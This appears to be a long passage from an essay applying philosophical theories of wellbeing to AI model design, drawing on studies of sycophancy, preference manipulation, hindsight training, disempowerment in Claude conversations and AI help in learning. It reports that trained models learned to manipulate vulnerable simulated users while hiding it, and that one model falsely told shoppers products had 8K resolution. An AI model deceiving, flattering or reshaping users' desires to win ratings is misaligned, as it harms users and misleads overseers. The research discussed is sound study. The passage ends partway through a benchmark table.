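The experiments also compared the endorsing model with a critical model rather than a neutral one, so some of the measured difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply but found that participants often took it as mild endorsement.

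Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in a letter to *Science* in July 2026. As quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), a personal blog, Meng argues that popular online comments and expert responses may not represent ordinary social life well, since people flatter one another there too. This is a fair objection to the claim that models are more sycophantic than humans, but it has less force against the three experiments, which compare two kinds of reply with each other. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant may seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

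The effects of longer use are still uncertain. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher not involved in the study, who has found that sycophancy tends to get worse over longer interactions. But users might learn to discount the praise, as some of the Reddit users had.

### Desires that adapt and desires that assistants create

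A user's total desire satisfaction can rise because their desires change, as well as because the assistant satisfies the desires they already have. A person can stop wanting what they can't have, or start wanting something that is easy to get.

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. Elster called this adaptive preference formation and distinguished it from deliberately changing one's desires. Suppose a novelist stops trying to get published after forty rejections. If she thought hard and decided to write for friends, she changed her desires deliberately. If she drifted into believing that she never cared about being published, her preferences may have adapted like the fox's. She could end up with the same desires either way, so a theory based only on her present desires has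 to treat the two cases alike.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who did heavy work at a brick kiln for less pay than the men. Jayamma didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, someone whom injustice has taught to expect very little can seem to be doing well. An assistant that works only from its users' requests would help such a person manage on low wages and never mention that they could ask for more.

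Distrusting every desire that has adapted would be wrong. People who become ill or disabled often find new things to want, and an outsider who dismissed those desires as second best would insult them. An assistant can avoid this by mentioning an option the user may not know about and then taking their answer seriously.

Assistants can also create desires. In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, the philosophers Eisikovits and Turner warn that sycophancy carries serious risks. They recall that when OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, many subscribers had grown attached to the older model's warm, agreeable manner and complained until the company restored access. The company gave these subscribers what they wanted, but they had acquired that desire by using the product, so satisfying it is weak evidence that the product had been good for them.

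Training can reward a model for changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, but if the model can influence them, it can earn a higher score by making people easier to please. The researchers compared eight definitions of the right target when preferences change. Each either permitted influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be of much use.

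Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Average ratings could easily hide this behaviour. But simulated users are simpler than real people, and the study doesn't show how often commercial assistants manipulate users this way.

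### Heathwood's defence

Heathwood defends actual desires in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005). Suppose a thirsty person wants to drink a glass of water, not knowing that it is contaminated. Many philosophers conclude that this desire doesn't count, because the person wouldn't have it if they knew the facts. Heathwood answers that satisfying the desire is good for the person in itself but bad for them overall, because the resulting illness will frustrate many of their other desires, such as to be free of pain, to go to work and to see their friends. The theory therefore implies that the person is better off not drinking the water, without having to exclude any desires.

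This works well for the novelist. Sending out the weak draft satisfies an impulse this week and may frustrate stronger desires for months. It also handles many cases of sycophancy, since a user who is told they were right in a quarrel may soon miss the friend they lost. In both cases, an assistant can take all of the user's desires at face value and still give advice they don't want to hear.

The defence works only if defective desires cause frustration later, and an assistant can prevent that frustration. Suppose a user wants to write a good novel by themselves, with a strength of 8. The assistant starts offering to write the chapters, and the user comes to want a new chapter every day, with a strength of 1, and always gets it. On a theory that adds up desires day by day, each satisfied desire adds its strength to the user's wellbeing and each frustrated desire subtracts it. If the ambition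 fades after 30 days, it subtracts 8 × 30 = 240 points over the year and the daily chapters add 365, for a total of +125. If the ambition lasts all year, it subtracts 2,920 points and the total is −2,555. On this count, the user is far better off if the assistant weakens the ambition until it disappears.

A desire theorist could reply that the old ambition still counts after the user has lost it. But then an accountant would seem to be worse off today because they wanted to be an astronaut at the age of six. The theorist could also count only global desires, which would exclude the user's desires for daily chapters. But the ambition would still be gone, and the user may now be quite content with a life of reading chapters without writing any.

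Parfit's drug case has the same structure. He had to stipulate that the addict would always have a supply, because real addictions frustrate so many other desires. An assistant that is cheap and available all day nearly meets that condition, although the developer can withdraw the model, as happened to the ChatGPT subscribers.

Another possible reply to the drug case comes from Heathwood, whom Plant quotes distinguishing what a person finds truly appealing from what they are merely disposed to try to get. The addict seeks the injection without finding it appealing, so a desire theorist can say that getting it does them no good. But the user in the chapter example may find each new chapter very appealing. To say that something has gone wrong there, a desire theorist would probably have to ask whether the user would have wanted this change if they had foreseen it, which is a question about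 informed desires.

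## Informed desires: an assistant that serves what users would want on reflection

The user who came to want a new chapter every day might have refused that change if they had foreseen it. Informed desire theory can explain why that possible refusal matters, because it bases wellbeing on what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. An assistant built on this theory would treat a request or a thumbs-up only as evidence of what the user would want on reflection.

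### Why desire theorists idealise

Heathwood's defence of actual desires depends on bad choices causing frustration later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a poor choice may cause none. An orphan has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can remain a monk or leave the monastery to become a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. He may never feel that anything is missing. His desire to stay concerns his life as a whole, so even a theory that counts only global desires counts it. Yet he might have had a better life outside. A desire theorist can explain this by saying he would have wanted to leave if he had known what the other lives were like.

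In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows and which may rest on mistakes, from their true preferences. These are the preferences the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Two years later, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, the philosopher Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant information to mind. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy.

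Brandt's test can identify problems that correcting a false belief would not fix. If a novelist sends out a rough draft because they believe literary agents will fix it, an assistant may need only one reply to correct them. Another novelist may never show anyone their work because a teacher once laughed at it. They may already know that one teacher's reaction is poor evidence about their writing, and the fear might fade only after they have gone over that fact many times, perhaps over months of conversations with the assistant.

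### Railton's better-informed self

The American philosopher Peter Railton gave the theory its best-known form in two papers published in 1986. Applied to the user of an assistant, his procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the actual user, with their own character, history and circumstances.
2. Give them complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation, and the imagination to take it all in.
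3. Remove any mistakes in how they reason about achieving their goals.
4. Ask what this better-placed self would want the actual user to want, if they were about to return to the actual user's position.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and clear fluids would help him more than milk. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

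Railton includes the last step because an informed person's desires for themselves can be useless to someone less informed. A person who knows everything wouldn't want a second opinion, but the actual user may badly need one. So Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual user, who still doesn't know many things, tires easily and feels hurt by criticism.

### What the informed novelist would want

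To answer the novelist, the assistant would imagine a version of them who knows that the second half of the draft drags, that many agents won't reread a book they have rejected, and how thirty rejections would feel. This informed self would also know why the novelist wants to send the book this week. If the novelist mostly wants readers, the informed self would probably want them to wait and revise. If their father is dying and longs to hear that the book has gone out, the informed self might want them to send it to three agents now and save the others for a better draft.

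The assistant can't consult the user's informed self. It has only what the user has said and its own opinion of the draft, which may be wrong. The best it can do is supply some of the missing information and see whether the user's desire changes. It could explain where it thinks the draft drags, admit that other readers may disagree, describe how agents usually treat a second submission, and ask what the user most hopes will happen. The user's reply would be better evidence of their informed desires than their original question.

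The user may hear all this and still want to send the book. An assistant that applied the theory carelessly could always conclude that they hadn't understood and keep arguing, which would soon become a way of getting what it prefers. An assistant should treat a considered answer as strong evidence of what the user would want on reflection, because the user knows much more than it does about their own life. It would need a specific reason to think otherwise, such as a remark showing that they still expect agents to repair the draft.

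Honesty matters on the informed-desire view in a way it doesn't under hedonism, because a novelist with false beliefs about their book can't form an informed desire about what to do with it. The assistant still has some freedom over when to give criticism. A novelist who asks for feedback at midnight before a job interview might, if fully informed, want their actual self to hear the criticism the next day.

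### No single self could know every life

The monk's case suggests that to be fully informed, someone would need to know what other lives are like from the inside. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the American philosopher David Sobel argued that no single person could know this about every life open to them.

Suppose the informed self tries out the possible lives one after another, remembering each. Some lives can't be experienced this way. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish, for instance, may be not knowing the alternatives, and someone who remembers twenty years in New York can't have that experience. The informed self could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But then they would suddenly remember many lives with conflicting values, and it is unclear why anyone should trust their judgement in that state.

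Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995. How a life feels depends on the personality of the person living it, and nobody can be both shy enough and bold enough to appreciate every life as its owner would. If we keep changing the informed self's personality so that it can appreciate more lives, it will no longer be the user.

These arguments are strongest against a theory that ranks whole lives. An assistant usually helps with narrower choices. The novelist has to choose between sending the book this week and revising it for a few months, and would be much the same person either way. A desire theorist could therefore require only the information relevant to a particular choice. That makes the theory easier to use, but someone has to decide what is relevant. If a user asks for help with a law school application, a developer has to decide whether the assistant should mention only the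 fees and job prospects, or also how many lawyers regret the career.

### Advice from a stranger

Even if an informed self could exist, the user might not care what that self thinks. A version of the novelist who had vividly experienced every great book might find the actual novelist's thriller trivial and wish the novelist would give up. Sobel suggested that an informed self might even regard the actual person's limited life much as people regard the prospect of severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

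Railton shared part of the concern. He thought that something can't be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to them at all, however rational and informed they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the resonance constraint, and also defends a stricter rule, that satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they actually have it. On this rule, opera tickets do me no good if I have no interest in them now, even if I would want them when fully informed. An assistant that followed it couldn't give the novelist a quieter, more literary book just because they would prefer it if they were informed. It would have to help them come to want that book first, or leave the thriller as it is.

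As another repair, Rosati proposed in 1996 that what people would want if they were informed bears on their good only if they would care about it when thinking calmly and sensibly in the ordinary way. A developer could approximate this by letting users choose which corrections they accept. A novelist might ask the assistant to point out any mistakes about publishing or weaknesses in the prose, but not to question whether they should be writing at all. People can set such limits unwisely, but the assistant's corrections would still rest on standards they accept.

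### A list of goods in disguise

A fully informed person might still have a strange desire. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If she is neither mistaken nor mentally ill, the theory implies that a life spent counting grass is best for her.

Some philosophers accept this. Others insist that she can't be thinking clearly, but if their only evidence is that she wants to count grass, they have built a view of worthwhile activities into their definition of clear thinking. A developer could easily make the same mistake by building an assistant that assumes any informed user would prefer learning Spanish to watching game shows. The assistant would then apply an objective list while claiming to serve the user's own desires. To test the assumption, the developer would have to give people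 the relevant facts and accept their preferences, even if some still preferred game shows.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raised a more basic problem, that desire theorists need a reason to prefer informed desires to ignorant ones. People trust a working watch more than a broken one because there is a correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. Similarly, it makes sense to trust informed desires more if information helps people detect what is good for them independently of their desires. But desire theorists deny that there is any such good, so they can't give this reason.

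Sobel argued in 2009 that information matters because it connects a person's attitudes to the options they actually face. A person who orders a dish without knowing what is in it wants the dish they imagine, and learning what is in it lets them form a desire about the real one. This gives the assistant a good reason to tell the novelist how agents behave, but no reason to replace the novelist's tastes with better ones.

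### Old values and new ones

Even informed desires can change over time, so adding information doesn't settle whether an assistant should serve the user's earlier or later desires. At the start of the year, the user who wanted to write a novel alone might have kept that ambition even after learning everything about the alternative. By December, equally well informed, they might prefer the daily chapters. Brandt thought changing desires were a serious problem for any attempt to maximise desire satisfaction, and partly for this reason he turned to happiness as the measure of a person's good.

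Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem when it arises for an assistant that learns its user's values. The assistant can keep adjusting to the user's current values or hold on to the ones they began with. Always adjusting would indulge excuses and passing moods, while holding on would trap people in values they had outgrown.

Lang imagines an advisor with two models of its user, one of the person they are and one of the person they hope to become. It gives whatever advice seems most likely to narrow the gap. The hoped-for self differs from Railton's informed self because people can aspire to things out of ignorance. In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The advisor appeals to their vegetarian ideals, and the user replies that this isn't who they are.

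When a user rejects a value that the advisor attributed to them, the advisor may have misunderstood them, or their values may have changed. They may also still hold the value but deny it because it is hard to live up to. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but someone making excuses could say either.

Lang's solution is for the advisor and the user to reason together and explain themselves to each other. By default, the advisor supports the values that the user has endorsed after deliberation, though the user can overturn them. If a change is sudden, large and poorly explained, the advisor asks for more explanation before updating its models. Lang also warns against defending the old values too firmly. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery despite believing that he ought not to, so an advisor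 that held Huck to his considered beliefs would have given him terrible advice.

The novelist who gave up on publishing after forty rejections presents the same difficulty. The assistant could remind her that publication used to be her main hope, ask what has changed, and accept her answer if she has thought it through.

Matthieu Queloz objects that the two sides of such a conversation are unequal. The assistant could cite 132 occasions when the user felt differently, and few people could argue with that. Lang accepts this in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), replying that strong evidence should be hard to resist, as it would be if thirty friends and relatives agreed. This is reasonable when the question is what the user used to value. But people who have truly changed also have a long record of feeling differently, so the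 record can't show that they haven't. And unlike the friends' testimony, an assistant's record may consist of conversations it helped steer.

### Asking later and simulating hindsight

A developer can't build Railton's informed self, but could ask users for a second rating after a few months, when they would know some of the facts they had lacked at first. A novelist with thirty rejections could then say whether they wished the assistant had been more frank.

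Later ratings can mislead, though, because good advice sometimes turns out badly and a lucky acceptance can make bad advice look good. The novelist also sees how only one of their two options turns out. If the assistant has changed what the novelist wants, they may approve of the change only because it happened.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to provide some of the benefit of hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. They trained small language models to advise shoppers, who might, for example, need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. In ordinary preference training, the evaluator rates the conversation as soon as the shopper has decided. In the hindsight version, the evaluator rates it after another model has simulated what happens next, such as the shopper discovering whether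 the television has 8K resolution.

A simplified calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose a television is worth 0.8 to the shopper if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A false claim from the chatbot leaves the shopper 90% sure that it does. Their expected value straight after the conversation is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62

A simulation based on the true features gives −1. The chatbot can raise the first number by making the shopper more confident, but it can raise the simulated one only by leading them to a better decision. Liang and colleagues argue that even a somewhat inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper.

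During ordinary training, satisfaction ratings rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One of the resulting models told a shopper comparing three televisions that two had 8K resolution. The hindsight-trained model correctly said that none of them did.

The training ratings came from a language model acting as the shopper, so the researchers also tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot immediately and again at the end, after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret. The purchase score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable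 option divided by the price paid.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer who looked only at those first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

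Shopping is an easy case for this method because the researchers assigned each requirement and could check whether the product met it. To simulate the novelist's hindsight, a developer would have to predict how literary agents would respond, how the novelist would feel and what the novelist would then care about. The simulation could also repeat the problem of changed desires, because a simulated user who had come to love the daily chapters would rate the assistant that wrote them highly.

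### Learning more about the user

A user with a personal problem rarely states a requirement as clearly as those shoppers did. A developer might hope that an assistant that knew more about the user could work out what they would want. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of giving a model such knowledge. The Google DeepMind researchers asked participants to talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and analysed data from the 992 people who finished.

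Each participant used one of three models, assigned at random. One kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a survey of their personality, life events and circumstances. Participants rated both personalised models as much more tailored to them.

Personalisation had little effect on most of the outcomes. Participants felt no closer to the personalised models, expressed no more regret about their decisions or what they had shared, and accepted no more of the impossible suggestions in a separate task about unusual uses for a household object. After the first session, they were less inclined to take advice from either personalised model. The extra instructions given to both models may be responsible. Another possible explanation is that participants disliked being known by a stranger,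 but the model with memory had no stored information about them yet.

Repeated use mattered more. In all three groups, participants came to see the model as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues report that they also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose model had a survey profile.

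These results count against the fear that any personalised model will quickly make people attached or over-reliant. They don't show that personalised advice came closer to what participants would have wanted on reflection, because the study didn't measure that. Its closest measure was regret, but five days is a short time for people to come to regret advice about a marriage. The researchers also chose the daily topics and told the models not to speculate about participants beyond the information provided. An assistant that tried to predict informed desires would have to speculate in this way.

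Akbulut and colleagues suggest using reflective endorsement, a person's approval after considering relevant information, to guide how personalised systems handle what people share. A user who no longer approved could find and delete what they had shared. This would also help with the Anchoring Problem, since users could remove an old statement of their values before the assistant cited it against them.

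### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for signs that the assistant was leading people away from the truth or from their own values. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic or their actions do not match their values.

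Sharma and colleagues give the example of a plan to clear a forest. An assistant could falsely convince someone that the land is only scrub. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or it could draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. Railton's procedure corrects the first problem, which is a lack of information. The other two depend on which values are a person's own, and Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover these for themselves.

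Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They looked for conversations where the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, or where the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. They rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

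The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some people had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives, then regretted it because the messages didn't sound like their own. The researchers detected no cases of distorted value judgements in this sample. The true rates are probably higher, because people often don't return to the same conversation to report a regret, and someone with a false belief may never discover that it is false.

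For an informed desire theorist, the 8% indicates where a developer should look for harm, not the share of people whom Claude harmed. A user who asks for the exact words of a difficult message might be glad of the help on reflection.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having made an inauthentic judgement or acted against their values, probably because those signs often included regret. Ratings can therefore reveal only the harms that users recognise. A later survey would have the same weakness if users still held the false belief.

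In a further test with 360 invented prompts, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among several candidates. Its choices didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. Such a model may still be a better guide than raw thumbs-ups.

Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four researchers worked there, and Claude models classified the conversations. Over 95% of the classifications were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but a model could still have rated a severe case as moderate within that margin. The researchers published their prompts and definitions, so other companies can run the same tests, but outsiders can't freely check the private conversations. Anthropic has acknowledged that AI companies often choose the questions in the studies they publish, and in a pilot programme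 it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data.

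## Objective lists: an assistant that protects knowledge, achievement and friendship

A user who never discovers that a belief is false can't report it as a harm, however well a company designs its surveys. An objective list theory that includes knowledge still counts the false belief as a loss. The theory can also explain what went wrong for the user who gave up writing and came to want a new chapter from the assistant every day. That user is content and gets what they want, but no longer achieves anything as a writer.

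### What goes on the list

Philosophers who accept the theory disagree about what belongs on the list. The table gives four lists: John Finnis's from *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Nussbaum's from *Women and Human Development*, Guy Fletcher's from a 2013 article, and the one Reichlin defends in *The Desirability of the Good* (2025).

| Philosopher | Items |
|---|---|
| Finnis | life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion |
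| Nussbaum | life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; control over one's environment |
| Fletcher | achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Reichlin | friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, health |

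Unlike the other lists, Nussbaum's names capabilities, which are things a person should be able to do or be. She meant it as a guide to what a just society owes its citizens. A government that followed it would make sure people were able to play but wouldn't require them to. Similarly, an assistant could give a user the chance to learn how their spreadsheet works and let them decide whether to take it.

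All four lists include friendship or something close to it, but Fletcher leaves out knowledge and Finnis has no separate item for achievement, so Reichlin slightly overstates the agreement in saying that all three goods appear on every list. The differences would affect an assistant's behaviour. If a user has the date of a battle wrong and nothing depends on it, correcting them does them a little good on Finnis's list, but on Fletcher's the assistant would need some further reason, such as that the user is writing a history book.

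Reichlin proposes five conditions for deciding what belongs on the list. Most people must want the thing most of the time, most people who get it must welcome it, and the satisfaction must last. People who have it without noticing must be able to come to appreciate it, and they must miss it badly when they lose it. Health is his clearest example of the last condition, because people seldom appreciate being well until they fall ill. Revenge fails because the satisfaction soon fades, and for the same reason Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs on the list.

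All five conditions concern what people want, enjoy or miss. Reichlin treats these attitudes as evidence that something is good, not as what makes it good, so the test is not a desire theory. A developer could look for this evidence in surveys, but would need to check every condition. For example, the subscribers who complained when OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model missed it, but most people had never wanted it.

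### Perfectionism

An objective-list theory can include knowledge and friendship without explaining why they are good for people. Perfectionists hold that they are good because they develop human nature. A perfectionist can say, for example, that knowledge is good for people because it develops their ability to reason and find things out. Thomas Hurka defended this view in *Perfectionism* (1993).

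Perfectionism can distinguish between two users who end up with the same knowledge. One novelist works out alone why a plot doesn't hold together, and another hears the answer from an assistant. A list that contains only knowledge treats them alike, but a perfectionist thinks the first did better because they used their own powers of reasoning. A perfectionist can also assess activities that no list mentions. To decide whether becoming skilled at directing AI systems is worthwhile, they would ask which human abilities the work develops.

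Reichlin prefers to avoid perfectionism because its traditional versions make further claims that are hard to defend. They rely on a theory of human nature, often hold up one kind of life as the ideal, and tend to value what only humans can do. Strict perfectionists also struggle to explain why pain, such as a toothache, is bad for someone even when it doesn't stop them from thinking or working.

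### Why the weights are hard

The simplest way to combine the items is a weighted sum:

W = Σₖ (wₖ × gₖ)

Here gₖ is how much of a good the person has, and wₖ is how much each unit of that good counts.

Suppose a user who is learning to program asks an assistant to finish an exercise so they can get to a friend's birthday dinner. If the assistant finishes it, the user gains 1 unit of knowledge and 4 of friendship. If it gives only hints, the user misses the dinner but gains 4 units of knowledge and 3 of achievement. With equal weights, giving hints scores 7 and finishing the exercise scores 5. If friendship counts double, finishing the exercise scores 9 and giving hints still scores 7.

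An objective list theorist can't weigh goods by how strongly the user desires them, as a desire theorist can, because the goods are supposed to matter whether or not the user wants them. None of the four lists includes numerical weights, and Reichlin denies that the theory needs any ranking of its items. An assistant can often avoid weighing the goods by finding an option that secures more of all of them. For example, it could finish the exercise now and offer to go through it with the user tomorrow.

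Adding up the goods may also be the wrong way to combine them. If the goods are summed, enough knowledge can make up for having no friends. A list theorist who finds this implausible could require a minimum of each good. Clark distinguishes additive theories from compositional ones, on which the order and shape of a life also matter. On a compositional theory, a life that begins with failure and ends in success can be better than one with the same goods and bads in reverse order. That would give the candid assistant in the ten-session example a further advantage, since its user starts badly and improves while the flattered user declines.

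### What particular items ask of an assistant

If knowledge is on the list, a truthful answer is good for the user in itself. The eighty-five-year-old loses something by wrongly believing their novel is good, even if they never discover the lie and would rather believe it. The loss may be small, and if pleasure is also on the list, their delight could outweigh it. But Parfit's list of bad things includes being deceived, so on his list the lie would also harm them in a second way.

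This doesn't require an assistant to tell users everything it knows. Learning how many commas a manuscript contains doesn't make its writer better off. The knowledge that matters most is about what is important in the person's life, such as whether they can write well.

Achievement gives an assistant a reason not to do all the work. Reichlin thinks modest projects such as stamp collecting count, as long as they have a recognisable place in human life. If an assistant completes a user's stamp catalogue, the user has the catalogue but not the achievement of completing it. Many tasks aren't part of any such project. If an assistant renews a user's car insurance, the user loses no achievement worth having and gains an hour to work on the catalogue. An assistant therefore needs to know what the user is trying to accomplish, which it can often learn by asking.

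Autonomy gives an assistant a reason not to decide for the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes autonomy as the informed and reflective living of one's own life, and notes that an objective list can include it as a good in itself. An assistant that picks a student's university reduces the student's autonomy, even if the choice is excellent, while one that explains what each university is like increases it. Reichlin allows that autonomy may be worth less to people who find decisions distressing, but thinks they can learn to value it with support. This leaves open whether other goods ever justify interfering with someone's choice.

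Friendship mostly gives an assistant reasons to support users' friendships with other people. It can help a user plan a visit or suggest that they ask a friend to read a draft. Philosophers disagree about whether an assistant could itself be a friend.

### The novelist's question

An assistant that followed Reichlin's list could begin by telling the novelist that finishing a first novel is an achievement, which is true even though the draft is weak. It would then use particular scenes to show where and why the draft drags, so that the novelist learned to see the problem themselves. It would recommend revising before sending the book out, because a good novel is a greater achievement than a weak one. It would leave the decision to the novelist, and might suggest a writing group for criticism and company.

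Suppose the novelist then asks the assistant to rewrite the second half. A hedonistic assistant might agree, since the result could please the novelist, the agents and the readers. If the list includes achievement, the assistant has a reason to suggest that the novelist first try revising one chapter with its notes, because a half written by the assistant would be less the novelist's own. But refusing would take a decision about the book away from its author, so the assistant could explain its concern once and then do as the novelist asks.

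### What happens when people delegate

This reasoning assumes that people who hand over their work learn less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand high school students who used OpenAI's GPT-4 in mathematics lessons. According to an earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes at a school in Turkey each had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and they then took an exam without help.

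The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their notes and textbook, and others used GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not the answer. The table shows the estimated average scores out of 100.

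| Condition | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The small difference in exam scores between GPT Tutor and the textbook could easily be due to chance. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had. A company that asked these students whether its product was helping them learn would have gotten misleading answers.

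Bastani and colleagues think students did badly on the exam mainly because they had asked GPT Base for answers and skipped the thinking. They doubt that it simply taught students its mistakes. GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for solutions, but students did about as badly on exam problems where it had rarely reasoned incorrectly about the practice versions.

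A later series of experiments removed the errors. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and gave some of them a chat window with GPT-5, which already had each solution. After 12 problems the window disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

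The first experiment exaggerated the difference because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but not those whom GPT-5 had helped past the threshold. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, they screened everyone with a test beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank, with 71% solved by the group that had received help and 77% by the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore better evidence that a few minutes of help makes people worse at solving problems alone than that it makes them give up.

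How people used GPT-5 seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

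*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several other trials. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in a supervised trial with 211 participants that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage once they had to work without it. Here too, participants had chosen how to use the assistant.

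Bastani's team has since tried to improve on hints. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues report a trial in a five-month Python course in Taipei in the first half of 2025. All 770 students in the analysis had an AI tutor that withheld answers until they had made a real effort. For half of them, an algorithm also chose the difficulty of each new problem, based on their conversations with the tutor and their attempts at earlier problems. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the rest on a written exam without AI. Because every student had the tutor, the trial can't show whether they would have learned more or less without it. The Hechinger Report adds that the students had volunteered and that those new to Python gained more than those with experience.

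The trials support a distinction between explaining and supplying answers more than a general warning against AI help. They also measure only the skill that people delegated. An adult who has forgotten how to multiply fractions may have lost very little on any plausible list, and may have spent the time they saved with their children. An objective-list theorist would want to consider both the lost skill and the use of the saved time before deciding that the help had been bad for them.

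### HumanAgencyBench

Following people for months is slow, so researchers have also tested whether assistants behave in ways that should protect goods like these. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models for their support of human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. Agency is narrower than wellbeing, but several of the benchmark's six dimensions correspond to items on the lists.

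| Dimension | What the assistant has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | ask for crucial information that the request leaves out | 12.8% |
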